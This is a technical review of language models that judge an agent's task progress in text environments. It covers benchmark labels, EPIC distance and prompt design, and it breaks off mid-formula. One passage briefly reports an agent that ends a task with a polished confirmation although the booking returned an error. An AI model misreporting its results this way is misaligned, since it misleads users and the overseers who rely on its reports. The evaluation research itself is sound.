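# Language Models as Judges of Task Progress in Multi-Step Text Environments: Reasoning Effort, Domain Differences and Recurring Errors

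## The environments, the judge and the reasoning settings

A progress judge is a language model that reads a goal and the record of an agent's work towards it, and returns a number for how much of the task the agent has completed. The agent, usually also a language model, works in turns. It issues an action, the environment (a program that simulates a kitchen, a shop or a game) returns text, and the agent chooses its next action based on that text.

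*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows, step by step, an agent's attempt to put a hot potato on the dining table of a simulated house. The agent goes to a countertop, where it sees bread and a potato. It takes the potato, goes to the microwave, heats the potato, goes to the dining table and puts the potato down. After each of these six actions, a second model, acting as judge, can read the record so far and rate the agent's progress on a scale from 0 to 1. A sensible rating should be low after the first action and well above a half after the fourth, when the agent has a hot potato and only needs to bring it to the table. The paper also shows a failed attempt at this task, in which the agent goes from a stove burner to a cabinet to a drawer, opens the drawer and another cabinet, finds nothing in either and ends up at the toaster. A sensible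 judge should keep its rating near zero throughout this attempt.

### Why final success is not enough

The simulated house provides no such number. *VH-GPO* (2026), a paper on training agents by reinforcement learning, uses a reward of 10 for these household tasks if the final state meets every condition of the task, and 0 otherwise. An agent that heats the potato but runs out of steps on the way to the table earns 0, the same as the agent that opened empty drawers.

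Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *World Potential Model* that a failed attempt may have got far before a late mistake, and that a successful one may contain needless exploration, long stretches without progress and even steps backwards. A single pass or fail at the end is therefore of little use to anyone who wants to know which steps helped, whether to debug the agent, choose its next action or train it.

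Hand-written rules for partial credit solve some of this problem. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the simulated house, reports the share of "goal-conditions" an attempt satisfies as well as plain success. The task of putting a hot potato on the countertop has three conditions: some object is hot, a potato is on the countertop, and a heated potato is on the countertop. An agent that has put a cold potato on the countertop therefore scores a third. An agent standing at the countertop with a hot potato in its hand also scores a third, although it needs only one more action, while the first agent must pick the potato up again, heat it and bring it back. Searching for the potato earns no credit, and somebody has to write the conditions for every type of task. A language model can already describe roughly what heating a potato involves, so it might measure progress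 more finely without such a list.

### Five text environments

Shen and colleagues use five environments in RewardPrediction, their benchmark of trajectories with a reference score at every step. In all five, the agent reads and writes only text. The environments differ in subject matter and in native reward, the reward that the environment's own code computes.

**ALFWorld** is the simulated house. Shridhar and colleagues took six types of chore from ALFRED, a benchmark in which agents see rooms through a camera, and built a text version of each. The agent has to place one or two objects; clean, heat or cool an object before placing it; or examine an object under a light. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) lists the commands as go to, take, put, open, close, toggle, heat, cool, clean and look. One command can cover several physical steps,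 such as "heat", which includes putting the object into the microwave and starting it. The agent can spend much of an attempt finding the object, since it may be in any of a dozen closed drawers and cabinets. The native reward is binary.

**TextWorld** (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) generates text adventure games to specification. In one game, the player must put a tiny grape on a dusty bench, and the winning commands are to go south twice, take the grape from a shelf, go west and put it on the bench. The starting room also holds a locked safe, a passkey and a chilled sandwich, none of which the player needs to win. Other quests do require unlocking things. In an example from Shen and colleagues, the agent must take a keycard, unlock a safe and move a shoe from the safe to a table. Generated games normally give a positive reward only when the player reaches a winning state, so RewardPrediction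 lists TextWorld as binary. The engine can optionally reward intermediate steps as well. It tracks a sequence of commands that would win from the current position, and gives a positive reward when the last command shortened that sequence and a negative one when it lengthened it. This requires access to the complete state of the game, which a judge reading the text does not have.

**BlocksWorld** is an old planning puzzle with coloured blocks on a table. This version comes from *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022). The agent has one hand and four actions: pick up a block from the table, unstack a block from another, put down, and stack. It can hold one block at a time and can lift only a block with nothing on top. In the paper's sample problem, a blue block sits on an orange one and the goal is the reverse. The plan is to unstack the blue block, put it down, pick up the orange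 block and stack it on the blue. A program checks whether the plan reaches the goal, so the reward is again binary. The first three moves achieve no part of the goal and are progress only because they make the fourth possible.

**ScienceWorld** (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) gives a graded score on 30 tasks drawn from the elementary school science curriculum and set in ten connected locations. The agent has 25 kinds of action, such as pick up, pour, mix, connect, activate and "focus on", which signals the object it means to work with. In one sample task, the agent must find out whether a metal fork conducts electricity. It finds the fork in the kitchen, carries it to a workshop, wires it into a circuit with a battery and a light bulb, and checks whether the bulb is on. It then puts the fork in a blue box if the fork conducts, or a green one if it doesn't. In the printed transcript, the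 score passes through 0.5 and 0.7 and reaches 1.0 when the agent puts the fork in the blue box.

The score rises as the agent meets required goals and between 2 and 15 optional subgoals. Wang and colleagues normalise it to between 0 and 1, while RewardPrediction lists it out of 100. It is the closest thing among the five to a built-in progress measure, but it does not always track progress. The optional subgoals, such as turning on the stove, favour the standard solution, so an agent boiling water over a campfire can have fewer points than one equally close to boiling it on the stove. A serious mistake also erases the score. *One STEP at a time* (2024), a paper on a planning agent, describes a penalty of −100 for errors such as focusing on an unapproved object, after which the task resets. To preserve some record of progress, its evaluation uses the highest positive score before the mistake.

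### WebShop and its reward formula

**WebShop** is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products, by Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*. The agent receives a shopping request and has two kinds of action: it can search for a phrase, or choose a button such as a product title, a size, "next page" or "buy". One sample request is for black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. Behind the request stand two attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole"), one option (the colour) and a price limit. The purchase ends the attempt and triggers the reward:

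$$r = r_{\text{type}} \times \frac{a + o + p}{A + O + 1}$$

Here A and O are the numbers of attributes and options in the request, and a and o are how many of each the purchased product matches. The term p is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the total number of requirements, counting the price as one.

Suppose a request for a jacket has six requirements: three attributes (waterproof, lightweight, machine washable), two options (blue, size large) and a price limit of 60 dollars. The agent finds a jacket with all three attributes, in blue, for 52 dollars, but buys it in medium. The purchase meets 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 of the 6 requirements, so if the product is the right type, the reward is 5/6, or about 0.83. The purchase is still a failure under WebShop's stricter measure, the success rate, because only a reward of exactly 1 counts as success.

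The factor r_type lowers the reward for products that have the requested attributes but are the wrong kind of product. In Yao and colleagues' example, butter and plant-based meat may both be cruelty-free, non-GMO and sold in packs of two. The factor is 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1, depending mainly on how much the nouns in the two product titles overlap. With a factor of 0.5 the jacket purchase would earn 0.42, and with 0.1 only 0.08. The published condition for 0.5 looks like a misprint, since it would halve the reward for products whose title and categories match. *AgentBench* (2023), a collection of agent tasks that includes WebShop, instead gives 0.5 for a weak title match where neither the query nor the category matches.

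The native reward is zero until the purchase, as *VH-GPO* points out, so an agent one click away from buying the right item has the same reward as an agent that has not yet searched. The reward also depends on exact matching against a list of attributes that the agent never sees. Yao and colleagues re-scored 200 purchases by hand, 100 from average human shoppers and 100 from experts, giving credit for synonyms such as "easy carry" where the request said "lightweight". The hand score was never below the automatic one. The mean hand and automatic scores were close for average shoppers (76.3 and 74.9 out of 100) but further apart for experts (89.9 and 81.5). A judge that accepts such synonyms can therefore be right even when it disagrees with the official reward.

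### What the judge reads

A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of actions and observations in one attempt at a task. A *prefix* is the part of the trajectory up to a given step. The judge scores that step without access to later steps or the outcome. In the notation of Shen and colleagues, the judge receives the goal, the observations and the actions up to step *t*, and returns an estimate of the reward at *t*.

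The judge needs the prefix, not just the latest observation, because these environments are *partially observed*, meaning that the text shows only part of the underlying state. Côté and colleagues give the example of a locked blue chest. What the chest means for the player depends on whether they picked up a blue key some rooms ago, which the description of the current room may not reveal. The game may even print the same "Taken" when the player picks up the key as when they pick up an apple. Similarly, in the potato task, when the agent reaches the dining table, the environment lists what is on the table but doesn't mention that the agent is holding a hot potato. A judge that saw only this observation couldn't tell the step from another aimless stop. BlocksWorld comes closest to an exception, since its problem descriptions state where every block is.

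Using a *language model as a judge* means prompting a general model for the score. The use is *zero-shot* if the model has had no training on labelled examples from the task or environment it is judging. The alternative is a trained critic, a model fitted to labelled trajectories. Zhao and colleagues note that such critics typically need annotation and training for each task, which becomes expensive when agents work across many tasks. Shen and colleagues call all their prompted judges zero-shot in this sense, but in their appendix they also use "Zero-Shot" as the name of the prompt that forbids reasoning.

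### Progress scores and verdicts

Much of the work on model judges concerns whether a finished attempt succeeded, rather than how far an agent has progressed. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tests such judges on 292 finished attempts by web agents. The judge sees the goal, the steps and the final page, and the generative models return a probability of success along with yes-or-no answers on side effects and needless repetition. This probability is easy to confuse with a progress score because both lie between 0 and 1. A success probability of 0.5 means the judge is unsure whether the agent finished, but a judge can give a progress score of 0.5 when it is certain that the agent is halfway. If an agent has just put the potato in the microwave, a good judge would firmly answer that it has not finished and give it a progress score somewhere in the middle.

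Other judges fall between these two extremes. *JET* (Teng, Cai and An, 2026) uses one to estimate the WebShop reward of shopping attempts when the true reward is unavailable. The judge looks at the whole attempt, as a verdict judge does, but the right answer can be a fraction such as 0.83. Researchers also commonly show a judge two trajectories and ask which is better, which *BabelJudge* (2026) describes as the standard approach. Zhao and colleagues use this pairwise comparison to judge progress. Their judge sees two unfinished attempts at the same task and picks the one that has got further, without giving a score.

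### Chain-of-thought and reasoning effort

*Chain-of-thought* is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Here, both the agent and the judge may write it. In *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), agents wrote "thoughts" between their actions, some of them about progress on the task. A thought does not change the environment or return an observation, but it stays in the agent's context and informs later actions. The judge reasons after the agent's steps, and its reasoning affects only the score. The reasoning settings described below apply to the judge.

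Shen and colleagues vary the reasoning settings in two ways. They change the prompt for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model: one version tells it to give a score immediately, on intuition, and the other tells it to review the history first. They keep the prompt fixed for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before answering by default, and change its *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much it reasons. The reasoning goes into a separate field, and the visible reply contains only the score.

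Changing the prompt compares a judge that reasons with one that does not, whereas changing the effort setting, which Shen and colleagues try at low and medium, compares a judge that reasons a little with one that reasons more. A small difference between low and medium would therefore not show how much reasoning contributes overall.

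## What true progress is and how a judge's error is measured

Testing whether more reasoning makes a judge more accurate requires a right answer for every step. WebShop's reward formula provides one for a finished purchase, but there is none for a half-finished chore. Researchers have instead used at least four different quantities, all called progress.

### Four quantities called progress

*Realised progress* is how much of the goal the work so far has achieved, regardless of who acts next. Zhao and colleagues call it retrospective and define it without reference to the policy (the rule an agent uses to pick its actions) that produced the attempt. They doubt that it has a natural scale. Saying that an agent is further along once it has found a necessary clue makes more sense than saying it is 0.63 of the way there. They therefore rely on pairwise comparison and construct a number from it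 only when some use requires one.

*Expected return* is the reward a particular agent can expect from the present point on. In reinforcement learning, a model of this quantity is called a value function, written $V^\pi(x)$ for a policy π in a situation x. The same kitchen can have a high value for a skilled agent and a low one for a clumsy agent, because the value depends on what the agent will do next. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTTG*, object to using it as a measure of progress for two practical reasons. A learned value model fits only the agent whose attempts it learned from, and where the reward comes only at the end, many situations share the same training target, which makes the estimates more alike.

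*Remaining work* is how much is still to do. Ye and colleagues count it in tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes. Their Token-to-Go at step *t* is

$$\text{TTG}_t = \sum_{u=t}^{T-1} n_u$$

where $n_u$ is the number of tokens the agent generates in action *u* and T is the number of actions in the attempt. The count includes reasoning and leaves out the environment's replies. A verbose agent has a higher count than a terse one in the same situation, so Ye and colleagues pool recorded attempts by models of several families and sizes and train a meter on all of them. A failed attempt never reaches the end, which leaves nothing to count. It gets an empty label in training and a large fixed cost when the meter is in use. They are careful to add that a failure label describes what happened in the recording, and does not mean that the task had become unsolvable.

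The fourth quantity is the environment's own *partial credit*, such as the ScienceWorld score or the share of goal-conditions in ALFWorld.

These quantities can differ widely for the same state. Suppose the agent in the potato task has found and heated the potato but put it on a side table instead of the dining table, and has two actions left. A reasonable reader might put its realised progress at a half or two-thirds. Its expected return is 0, because it needs three more actions (take the potato, go to the dining table, put it down). A competent agent in the same kitchen with thirty actions left would have an expected return close to 1. The remaining work is three actions for either agent, half of the six that the whole task takes. ALFWorld's native reward is 0, and its goal-conditions give a third, since something is hot but no potato is on the dining table. A judge that answers 0.5 is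 therefore about right, much too high, much too low or a little too high, depending on which quantity the dataset treats as true progress.

### How RewardPrediction builds its trajectories

Shen and colleagues start from a definition that belongs with remaining work. The reward of a state is one minus its distance from the goal:

$$R(s_t, g) = 1 - \lVert s_t - \phi(g) \rVert$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step *t*, *g* is the goal as written, and $\phi(g)$ is the state that the goal describes. A text description of a kitchen, for example, does not give such a distance, so the labels use how far along an expert demonstration the step lies as a proxy.

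Each task has two trajectories. The successful one begins as an expert demonstration of T steps, and its *t*-th step is labelled t/T. To weaken the link between a trajectory's length and its score, Shen and colleagues then add zero to three random steps, distributed between the beginning and the end. These added steps keep the reward the environment gives them. The failed trajectory comes from an agent that acts at random, and all its steps are labelled 0 under the general rule. To avoid labelling accidental progress as failure, Shen and colleagues discard any random trajectory that overlaps with the expert's or matches part of it.

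In the hot-potato example, the expert takes six steps, so the labels rise by a sixth per step: 1/6 on arriving at the countertop, 2/6 on taking the potato, 3/6 at the microwave, 4/6 once the potato is hot, 5/6 at the dining table and 1 once the potato is on it. A seventh, random step takes the agent to the toaster. The potato stays on the table and the environment still counts the task as complete, so the label remains 1. In the paired failure, the agent wanders between cabinets and drawers, and all seven labels are 0.

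The benchmark has 1,227 such pairs, or 2,454 trajectories. ALFWorld contributes 336 pairs (56 for each of its six types of chore), WebShop 300, BlocksWorld 250, ScienceWorld 191 and TextWorld 150. The successful WebShop trajectories were sampled from 711 successful sessions by human shoppers.

### What the labels reward

The rule t/T measures progress by time. Every expert step counts the same, so walking to the countertop adds as much progress as heating the potato. The expert also seems to know where things are, since its first move leads straight to the required object in both ALFWorld successes that Shen and colleagues print. Finding the potato can be most of the work for an ordinary agent, but the rule labels it as one sixth of the task.

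The weakness of the rule is clearer in sessions by human shoppers, because they browse. In one session the request is for black ankle-strap sandals under 80 dollars. The shopper searches and then clicks "next" three times, which raises the label from 0.14 to 0.57. Choosing the colour black, which the request specifies, adds only 0.14. In another session the shopper opens a pasta product (0.40), reads its description (0.60) and clicks back to the same product page (0.80), so the label doubles between two views of one page. The shopper did confirm that the pasta is gluten-free, but that is much less than two-fifths of the task.

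The rule also uses the total number of actions in a session, which a judge given only the prefix cannot determine. The opening search has the label 0.20 in the pasta session and 0.14 in the sandal session only because the first shopper took five actions in all and the second took seven. Some of a judge's error in WebShop is therefore unavoidable.

A failed run's label of 0 can contradict the labels of the successful run it is paired with. The goal in one BlocksWorld task is to put red on blue and blue on orange, starting from a pile with red on top of orange on top of blue. The expert and the random agent both start by unstacking red, and the environment returns the same text to both. But the expert's step is labeled 0.13 (one step in eight, rounded) and the random agent's is labeled 0.00. The overlap filter evidently did not remove this pair. A judge that gives the same text the same score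 must have a total error of at least 0.125 across the two steps. The WebShop pasta task has a milder case. The shopper's search for "gluten free" is labeled 0.20, while the random agent's search with the opening words of the request is labeled 0, though it also finds a product within the budget.

A more serious problem is that the failed attempts include no near misses, such as leaving the hot potato on the wrong table. A random agent rarely makes progress, and the filter is supposed to remove the attempts where it does. In the sandal task, the failed attempt consists of a search for "plant based" followed by a comparison of jerky flavours. A judge can recognise this failure without any sense of progress, because the agent is looking at the wrong kind of product.

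Failures by competent agents look different from random ones. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an agent that authenticates the user, narrates a plan and ends with a polished confirmation, even though the booking returned an error. Judges tend to pass such attempts because they read like successes. That paper concerns verdicts on finished attempts, but judges face the same difficulty when they score progress during an attempt, and RewardPrediction's random failures barely test for it. A low error on the benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a judge can give a lower score to a plausible agent that has gone wrong.

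### Labels from a planner and from the score

Zhao and colleagues avoid some of these problems in ALFWorld by asking the environment's planner how many steps remain. If L(x) is the length of an expert plan from situation x to the goal, and $x_0$ is the start, their score is

$$P(x) = 1 - \frac{L(x)}{L(x_0)}$$

On a clean expert path, this score equals t/T. After one of six steps, five remain, and 1 − 5/6 is 1/6. The two rules differ once an agent leaves the path. With the hot potato on the side table, the planner needs three more steps, so the score is 0.5 whether or not the attempt later succeeds. The score can also fall. If an agent began by shutting the potato in a drawer and walking away, it would need seven steps instead of six because it would have to go back and open the drawer, and its score would be −1/6.

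Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this measures remaining work, which they use as a proxy for realised progress. The proxy should fail during search, for example. An agent that has opened eleven of twelve cabinets and found them empty has learned that the potato must be in the last one. But the planner's plan is no shorter than before, because it was already based on the full state of the house, including the potato's location.

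As a precaution, they dropped every ALFWorld pair whose scores differed by 0.12 or less when building pairs of situations for a judge to compare. Neighbouring steps in the six-step potato task can still be compared, because each step is worth 0.17. In tasks of nine or more steps they are excluded, so longer tasks test only coarser differences. They also inspected 100 random pairs by hand and agreed with the planner's ordering in every one, though the error rate could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence. That is accurate enough for deciding which of two attempts is ahead, but it does not establish that a planner score of 0.5 means the task is half done.

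In ScienceWorld, Zhao and colleagues use the game's own score, which they consider a more direct measure because it records which parts of the task the agent has satisfied. The ScienceWorld examples in RewardPrediction appear to use this score too, although the general rule is t/T. In one, the agent must find a living thing and move it to a yellow box. The label jumps from 0.17 to 0.67 when the agent focuses on a baby wolf, and reaches 0.75 when it picks the wolf up. It then stays there for five steps while the agent carries the wolf through the kitchen and the hallway and opens the door to the living room. Under t/T, those five steps would account for more than a third of the task. The label also rises in the paired failure, where the random agent happens to open a door and gets 0.08, the same score the expert got for doing so.

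A judge that credits each leg of a journey is therefore right in ALFWorld and wrong in ScienceWorld. When its error differs between the two, the labels may account for part of the difference.

### EPIC distance

RewardPrediction measures error by the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which comes from Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. They wanted to compare two reward functions directly, without first training an agent on each. The difficulty is that rewards can differ on paper and still recommend the same behaviour. Doubling every reward changes nothing about which policy is best. Nor does *potential shaping*, which adds the term

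$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for a move from state *s* to state *s'*. Here Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 on later rewards. Shaping pays the agent for moving to a state with a higher number and charges it for moving back, so over a whole attempt the payments cancel except for a part that depends on the starting point. EPIC first converts each reward function into a standard form from which any shaping has dropped out, and then computes

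$$D = \frac{\sqrt{1-\rho}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

where ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two, a number from −1 to 1 for how closely they follow a common straight line.

For progress scores the first stage falls away. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contains the short proof. If the reward depends only on the state that the agent has reached, the standard form is

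$$C(R)(s') = R(s') - \mathbb{E}[R(S')]$$

which is the original reward minus a constant, and correlation ignores constants. Shen and colleagues adopt this simplification, so their error is a function of the plain correlation between the judge's scores and the labels.

*STARC* (2023) gives an equivalent form that is easier to picture. D is half the straight-line distance between the two lists of scores after each is shifted to have mean zero and rescaled to length one. Identical patterns give 0, uncorrelated ones 0.707 and exactly opposite ones 1. D is not linear in the correlation ρ. A ρ of 0.9 already gives a distance of 0.22, and a ρ of 0.5 gives 0.5.

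The distance is zero whenever one list is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes this as an advantage, since the measure recognises equivalent reward functions even when their numerical values differ. For a progress judge it is also a drawback, because a judge that rates every finished task as 50% complete can still have a distance of zero.

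Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits the damage from using the wrong reward. If an agent follows the best policy for reward B while the true reward is A, its loss is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D(R_A, R_B)$$

The factor K is large if the best policies often make moves that are rare in the sample used to compute the distance. If they make moves that never appear in the sample, no finite K exists, so the bound gives no guarantee. A RewardPrediction pair contains one expert path and one random walk, and an agent that uses a judge to choose its actions will reach many states that are on neither. The theorem is a reason to favor the measure, but it offers little assurance about an agent that acts on the judge's scores.

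### Average error, bias and rank

*Mean absolute error* (MAE) is the average size of the gap between the judge's score $\hat r_i$ and the true score $r_i$, and *bias* is the average of the gap with its sign:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat r_i - r_i| \qquad\qquad \text{bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat r_i - r_i)$$

A positive bias means that the judge is too generous. Unlike EPIC distance, both measures are affected by the scale and offset of the judge's scores. *Rank correlation* (commonly Spearman's) discards even more information than EPIC distance does. It replaces each score with its rank and correlates the ranks, so it ignores how far apart the scores are. The pairwise test of Zhao and colleagues also depends only on order.

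The right measure of a judge's error depends on how the judge is used. Teng and colleagues choose their WebShop judge by MAE, which suits a reward whose values have a meaning (5/6 is five requirements out of six), and they also report correlation. But their system uses the judge to decide which version of an agent program to keep, and they point out that what matters then is whether the better version gets the higher mean score. They call the true reward lost through a wrong choice the selection regret. Suppose two versions have true mean rewards of 0.62 and 0.66. A judge that scores both 0.2 too low still ranks them correctly, while one that scores the first 0.03 too high and the second 0.03 too low ranks them in the wrong order.

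### Three judges on the potato task

Three judges score the potato pair, which has one successful attempt and one failed attempt. In the successful attempt, Judge A gives a third of the credit for taking the potato, a third for heating it, a third for delivering it, and none for walking. It gives no credit to the failed attempt. Judge B gives half of Judge A's score at every step. Judge C gives the same scores as Judge A for the successful attempt, but gives 0.3 to every step of the failed one.

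| Step | True | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to countertop | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take potato | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Go to microwave | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Heat potato | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Go to dining table | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Put potato down | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Go to toaster (random) | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Each of seven failed steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

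Over all fourteen steps, the measures come out as follows.

| Judge | EPIC distance | Rank correlation | MAE | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.089 | 0.96 | 0.036 | −0.036 |
| B | 0.089 | 0.96 | 0.179 | −0.179 |
| C | 0.248 | 0.86 | 0.186 | +0.114 |

For A, the correlation is 0.984, so D is the square root of 0.016/2, or 0.089. A differs from the labels by 1/6 at three steps, each just after the agent has walked somewhere. These errors add up to 0.5, so the mean absolute error is 0.5/14, or 0.036. One could argue that A is right about these steps and the labels are wrong.

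By MAE, B and C are almost equally poor. By EPIC distance, B is as good as A, because halving the scores doesn't change the correlation, while C is nearly three times worse. EPIC distance is more useful if the scores serve to rank situations within this task, since B would never put an aimless step above a productive one, while C does, giving 0.3 to searching an empty drawer and 0 to reaching the countertop where the potato is. But if the agent is to stop as soon as its score passes 0.9, B is useless, because it never gives more than 0.5, even with the potato on the table.

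C's overall bias of +0.114 is also less informative than the two biases it averages, +0.30 on the failure and −0.07 on the success, because they partly cancel. A judge that is lenient with failures and strict with successes could have an overall bias close to zero.

MAE can be the same for judges that make different errors. On this pair, a judge that always answers 0 has an MAE of 0.321. A rule that ignores the text and raises its score by a seventh with every step has the same MAE, even though it gives a wandering agent full marks at the end.

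### Failed trajectories and the "time equals progress" rule

Correlation measures how two lists vary together, so it is undefined when one list never changes. All seven labels of the failed potato attempt are 0, so their variance is zero. The formula for ρ divides by that variance, which leaves D undefined whatever the judge answers. If D were computed only on the successful attempt, A, B and C would all have a distance of 0.110, which would not show that C scores the failed attempt too high.

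Shen and colleagues write that they average the distance across all trajectories but do not say how they treat the flat ones. The figures for their simplest baseline suggest an answer. This *monotonic baseline* ignores the text and gives step *t* of a trajectory of length *T* the score *t/T*, whether the trajectory succeeds or fails. Its reported distance is 0.532 in ALFWorld, 0.508 in ScienceWorld, 0.535 in WebShop, 0.589 in BlocksWorld and 0.536 in TextWorld, and 0.540 overall. The overall figure is the unweighted mean of the five, so TextWorld's 150 pairs count as much as ALFWorld's 336.

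Suppose that the calculation pools each success with its paired failure and computes one correlation for both. The paper contains no such derivation, but it is short. Let each trajectory have *n* steps, with no random steps added. The labels are 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1 for the success and 0 for the failure, while the baseline predicts 1/n up to 1 for both. Write *m* for the mean of those rising values and *s*² for their variance:

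$$m = \frac{n+1}{2n}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{n^2-1}{12n^2}$$

The predictions have variance s². The labels, half of which are 0, have variance s²/2 + m²/4. The covariance is s²/2. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives

$$\rho = \frac{s}{\sqrt{2s^2 + m^2}}$$

The distance is then 0.551 for five steps, 0.538 for ten and 0.532 for twenty. As the trajectories grow longer, ρ approaches 1/√5 and the distance approaches 0.526. The actual potato pair, which has an extra step at the toaster, has a distance of 0.554. These values are close to the published ones.

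Two environments deviate, both in directions that make sense. In the ScienceWorld example with the wolf, the failure's labels rise a little, which favours a rule that always rises, and the distance for that pair is 0.520. In BlocksWorld, a random move after the goal is reached can lift the block that the expert has just stacked. If the reward then returns to 0, one such step at the end of a four-move plan raises the baseline's distance from 0.558 to 0.707.

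Other conventions fit less well. Leaving out the failures would give the baseline about 0.08 on the potato task, because time predicts the labels of a success very well. Counting an undefined correlation as zero would give about 0.39. Assigning the worst distance, 1, to every flat failure would also give about 0.54, but then no judge could average below 0.5 where all the failures are flat, and Shen and colleagues report distances as low as 0.115 in TextWorld. The published figures therefore appear to be computed from pairs.

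If they do, the distance depends heavily on whether the judge can tell a success from a random failure. In the potato pair, the gap between the average label of the success (0.64) and that of the failure (0) accounts for 69% of the variation in the labels, and the rise within the success accounts for the other 31%. A judge that recognised from the first step which of the two attempts it was reading could give every step of the success the same score and every step of the failure 0. It would not track progress at all, but its distance would be 0.288 on the potato pair and between 0.29 and 0.32 on clean pairs of five to twenty steps. The best prompted judge in the benchmark has an overall distance of 0.322.

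No real judge could tell successful attempts from failed ones at the first step, when a walk to a countertop looks much like a walk to a stove burner. Even so, a judge could have a pooled distance of about 0.3 if it recognized relevant activity well but estimated poorly how far that activity had progressed. Reporting a second distance, for the successful trajectories alone, would separate these two abilities.

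## What the judge is shown and how it is asked

In RewardPrediction, the judge scores each step of an attempt in a separate call to the model. Suppose the agent in the potato task has taken five actions and is now at the dining table. The call contains the goal, a log of the five actions in order with the observation that followed each, and an instruction to rate the agent's progress from 0 to 100. The judge replies with an integer score in JSON, a text format that programs can parse, such as {"reward": 80}. Dividing by 100 gives 0.80, close to the label of 0.83. The division affects mean absolute error but not EPIC distance. After the agent's next action, the judge rates progress again in a new call with the longer log.

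### The two prompts

Shen and colleagues give every judge the full, unsummarised log in a context window of 8,192 tokens, which normally has to hold the judge's reasoning and answer as well. They set the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, to 0.01. The model then almost always picks its most likely continuation, so a repeated call should return nearly the same score. As a result, the scores no longer show how uncertain the judge was. A judge that assigns 40 and 70 nearly equal probability would still return the same one nearly every time.

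Both prompts tell the model it is an expert in evaluating task progress and give it the same log. Besides inviting or forbidding reasoning, they differ in their scoring instructions. Only the chain-of-thought prompt tells the judge to be strict, and only the no-thinking prompt tells it to base its score on the final state in the history. If the judge's errors differ between the prompts, this wording could be part of the reason.

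It is also unclear where the model is meant to write its reasoning. The chain-of-thought prompt requires JSON, and its sample answer contains only a reward field. A model that followed this format strictly would write no visible analysis. Qwen3-14B, the model in the results table, can reason in a separate block before it replies, so it could follow the format and still reason. But the appendix uses Qwen-2.5-14B as its example, which has no such block.

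Neither prompt defines progress, mentions that the ALFWorld labels count expert steps, or describes what would deserve a 50, so the judge has to choose a definition. Both prompts use 50 as the sample answer, which could pull an uncertain model towards the middle of the scale.

### Judging afresh or keeping a summary

A *stateless* judge scores each step separately and keeps nothing from its earlier calls. A *stateful* judge may keep intermediate results. In the version Shen and colleagues describe, the model writes a summary of the world and updates it at every step.

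When the agent reaches the dining table, a stateless judge must work out from the log again that the agent took the potato at the second step and heated it at the fourth. A stateful judge would already have a note that the agent is holding a hot potato, and would only need to add the new location. It would also have less to read. Over a seven-step attempt, a stateless judge reads 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28 log entries, while a judge that reads only its summary and the latest step reads seven. Over fifty steps, they read 1,275 and 50. The attempts that Shen and colleagues print have between four and thirteen steps, so rereading adds little work there.

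Errors in a summary persist. If the judge fails to record that the potato is hot, every later score may be too low, whereas a stateless judge that overlooks the heating once can notice it on the next call. A summary can also include things that never happened. StateFactory, the scoring method that Shen and colleagues propose as an alternative to a judge, keeps a running description of the world, and its prompt includes an explicit instruction not to copy anything from the goal into that description unless the agent has observed it. Because stateless scores are produced independently, a judge may give 60 at one step and 50 at the next even though the agent has undone nothing.

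The paper reports no result for a stateful judge. The results table, which Shen and colleagues repeat on their project page, has four rows for prompted judges, one for each model at each reasoning setting. None is labelled stateful, and both printed prompts supply the whole history. The benchmark therefore does not show whether a summary would make a judge more accurate. StateFactory's results do not show this either, because it computes its score from the similarity between descriptions rather than by asking a model for a number.

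### Three ways to ask

RewardPrediction has the judge give a *direct number*. A number is the most convenient answer to use, but the judge needs its own standard for what 40 or 70 means and has to apply it consistently across calls.

In their pairwise test, Zhao and colleagues ask for a *comparison* of progress in two situations, so the judge doesn't have to score either one. For example, it can compare a potato on the counter with a hot potato in the agent's hand without deciding whether the second deserves 0.5 or 0.67. The judge reasons first and then answers A or B. The two situations may come from different attempts with no steps in common, so it cannot simply pick the longer log.

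In the third form of question, the judge places a situation on a *ladder of milestones*. Zhao and colleagues make one ladder per task by giving a model the task description and a single successful expert attempt, and asking it for four to ten milestones between "not started" and "task complete". Each milestone has to describe a state that a reader could verify from the agent's log, not an action or a step number. The model also assigns each milestone a coordinate between 0 and 1 according to how much progress it represents. In their example, seeing a cup is worth 0.10, picking it up 0.25 and reaching the sink with it 0.40.

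The judge then reads a new situation and picks the milestone that best matches it, without access to the expert attempt. The prompt warns it not to credit progress that the agent has not yet made. If $m_0, \dots, m_K$ are the milestones and $\phi_0, \dots, \phi_K$ their coordinates, the score of a situation *x* is

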